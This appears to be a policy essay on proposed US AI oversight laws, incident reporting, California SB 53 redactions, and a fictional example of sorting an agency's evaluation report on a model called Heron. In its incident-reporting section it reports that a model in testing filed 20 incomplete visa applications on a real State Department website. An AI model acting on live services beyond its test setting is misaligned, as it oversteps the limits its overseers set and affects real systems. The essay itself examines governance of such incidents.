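| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluation of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones | Discussion draft |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called it the most serious bipartisan attempt yet at a comprehensive AI law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that three later, stronger proposals (the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department without overriding stricter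 state laws.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would inform officials and Congress more than the public. Developers would have seven days to report an incident, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours of receiving the report if the risk of serious harm was high. Fines could reach $2 million.

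The White House has moved in a similar direction without a new law. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that it later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies would send their incident reports to federal officials, so the public might still learn little.

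The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do more to prevent secret rules. The Commerce Department would have to make its regulations through the ordinary public process of publishing drafts and taking comments. The department could also set standards for how companies justify redactions in their safety documents.

#### Redactions under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

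A reader of a redacted document therefore knows that something is missing and can ask about it. An investigator can later compare the company's explanation with the original. But nobody has to approve the redactions before publication, so a company could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret and hope that the state never checks.

SB 53 also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines them without naming companies. These summaries will be similar to the statistics De Mooy wants from the federal government, and will show whether this kind of reporting contains enough detail to be useful.

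### Sorting an evaluation report

Suppose a government agency tests an unreleased model called Heron for its hacking and biology skills, and asks the developer to delay it. The model and the results are fictional. The agency could sort the main lines of its report as follows:

| Line in the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agency reviewed a model for 26 days and asked for a delay | Publish now; name Heron when it is released or abandoned | The decision reveals no method of attack |
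| Heron took over a simulated company network in 14 of 20 attempts | Share with the developer and allied testers; publish at release | Spies could use the score to choose a target before release |
| Testers set up two of the 20 attempts wrongly | Publish with the score | Outsiders need it to judge the result, and embarrassment is no ground for secrecy |
| The test questions and answers | Share with other testers under a confidentiality agreement | Developers could train models on them |
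| Heron found an unknown flaw in hospital software and wrote a working exploit | Share with the software's maker at once; publish the flaw after the fix | The maker needs the details, and classification could keep them from its engineers |
| With Heron, 9 of 30 beginners grew a harmless test virus; with only a search engine, 7 of 30 did | Publish now, without naming Heron | The numbers contain no instructions |
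| A transcript in which Heron solves a difficult step in making a dangerous virus | Classify | The transcript is itself a set of instructions |
| An intercepted message shows that a foreign group is stuck on that step | Classify | Publication could expose the intelligence source |
| One of the three reviewers thought the evidence did not justify a delay | Publish now, with as much of the reasoning as possible | Outsiders would otherwise think that the experts agreed |

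The biology result shows why numbers matter more than a one-line conclusion. The agency could truthfully announce that more beginners succeeded with Heron, but a difference of two people out of 30 could easily be luck, and the virologist would see this from the numbers. The agency might still be right to ask for a delay because of the transcript, which she could not read. It could tell her that the decision rested on a separate classified finding, so she would know which part of the case she had answered.

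The developer also needs to act on the transcript. If its engineers have no clearances, the agency can write them an unclassified list of warning signs, as NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

The decision about the hospital flaw is the easiest to get wrong. An official might classify the exploit because it is dangerous, and the NSA might want to keep it for spying. Hospitals would then stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw, including people using another company's model. The agency should send the details to the software's maker on the day it confirms them, without waiting for the review of Heron to end.

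Before the agency publishes, someone should read all the public lines together. Suppose the dissenting reviewer's explanation names the dangerous virus, and a note on the biology test mentions the stage at which most beginners failed. Each detail might be harmless alone, but an attacker who read both would know what to ask a model about. The agency could remove the name of the virus and leave the rest.
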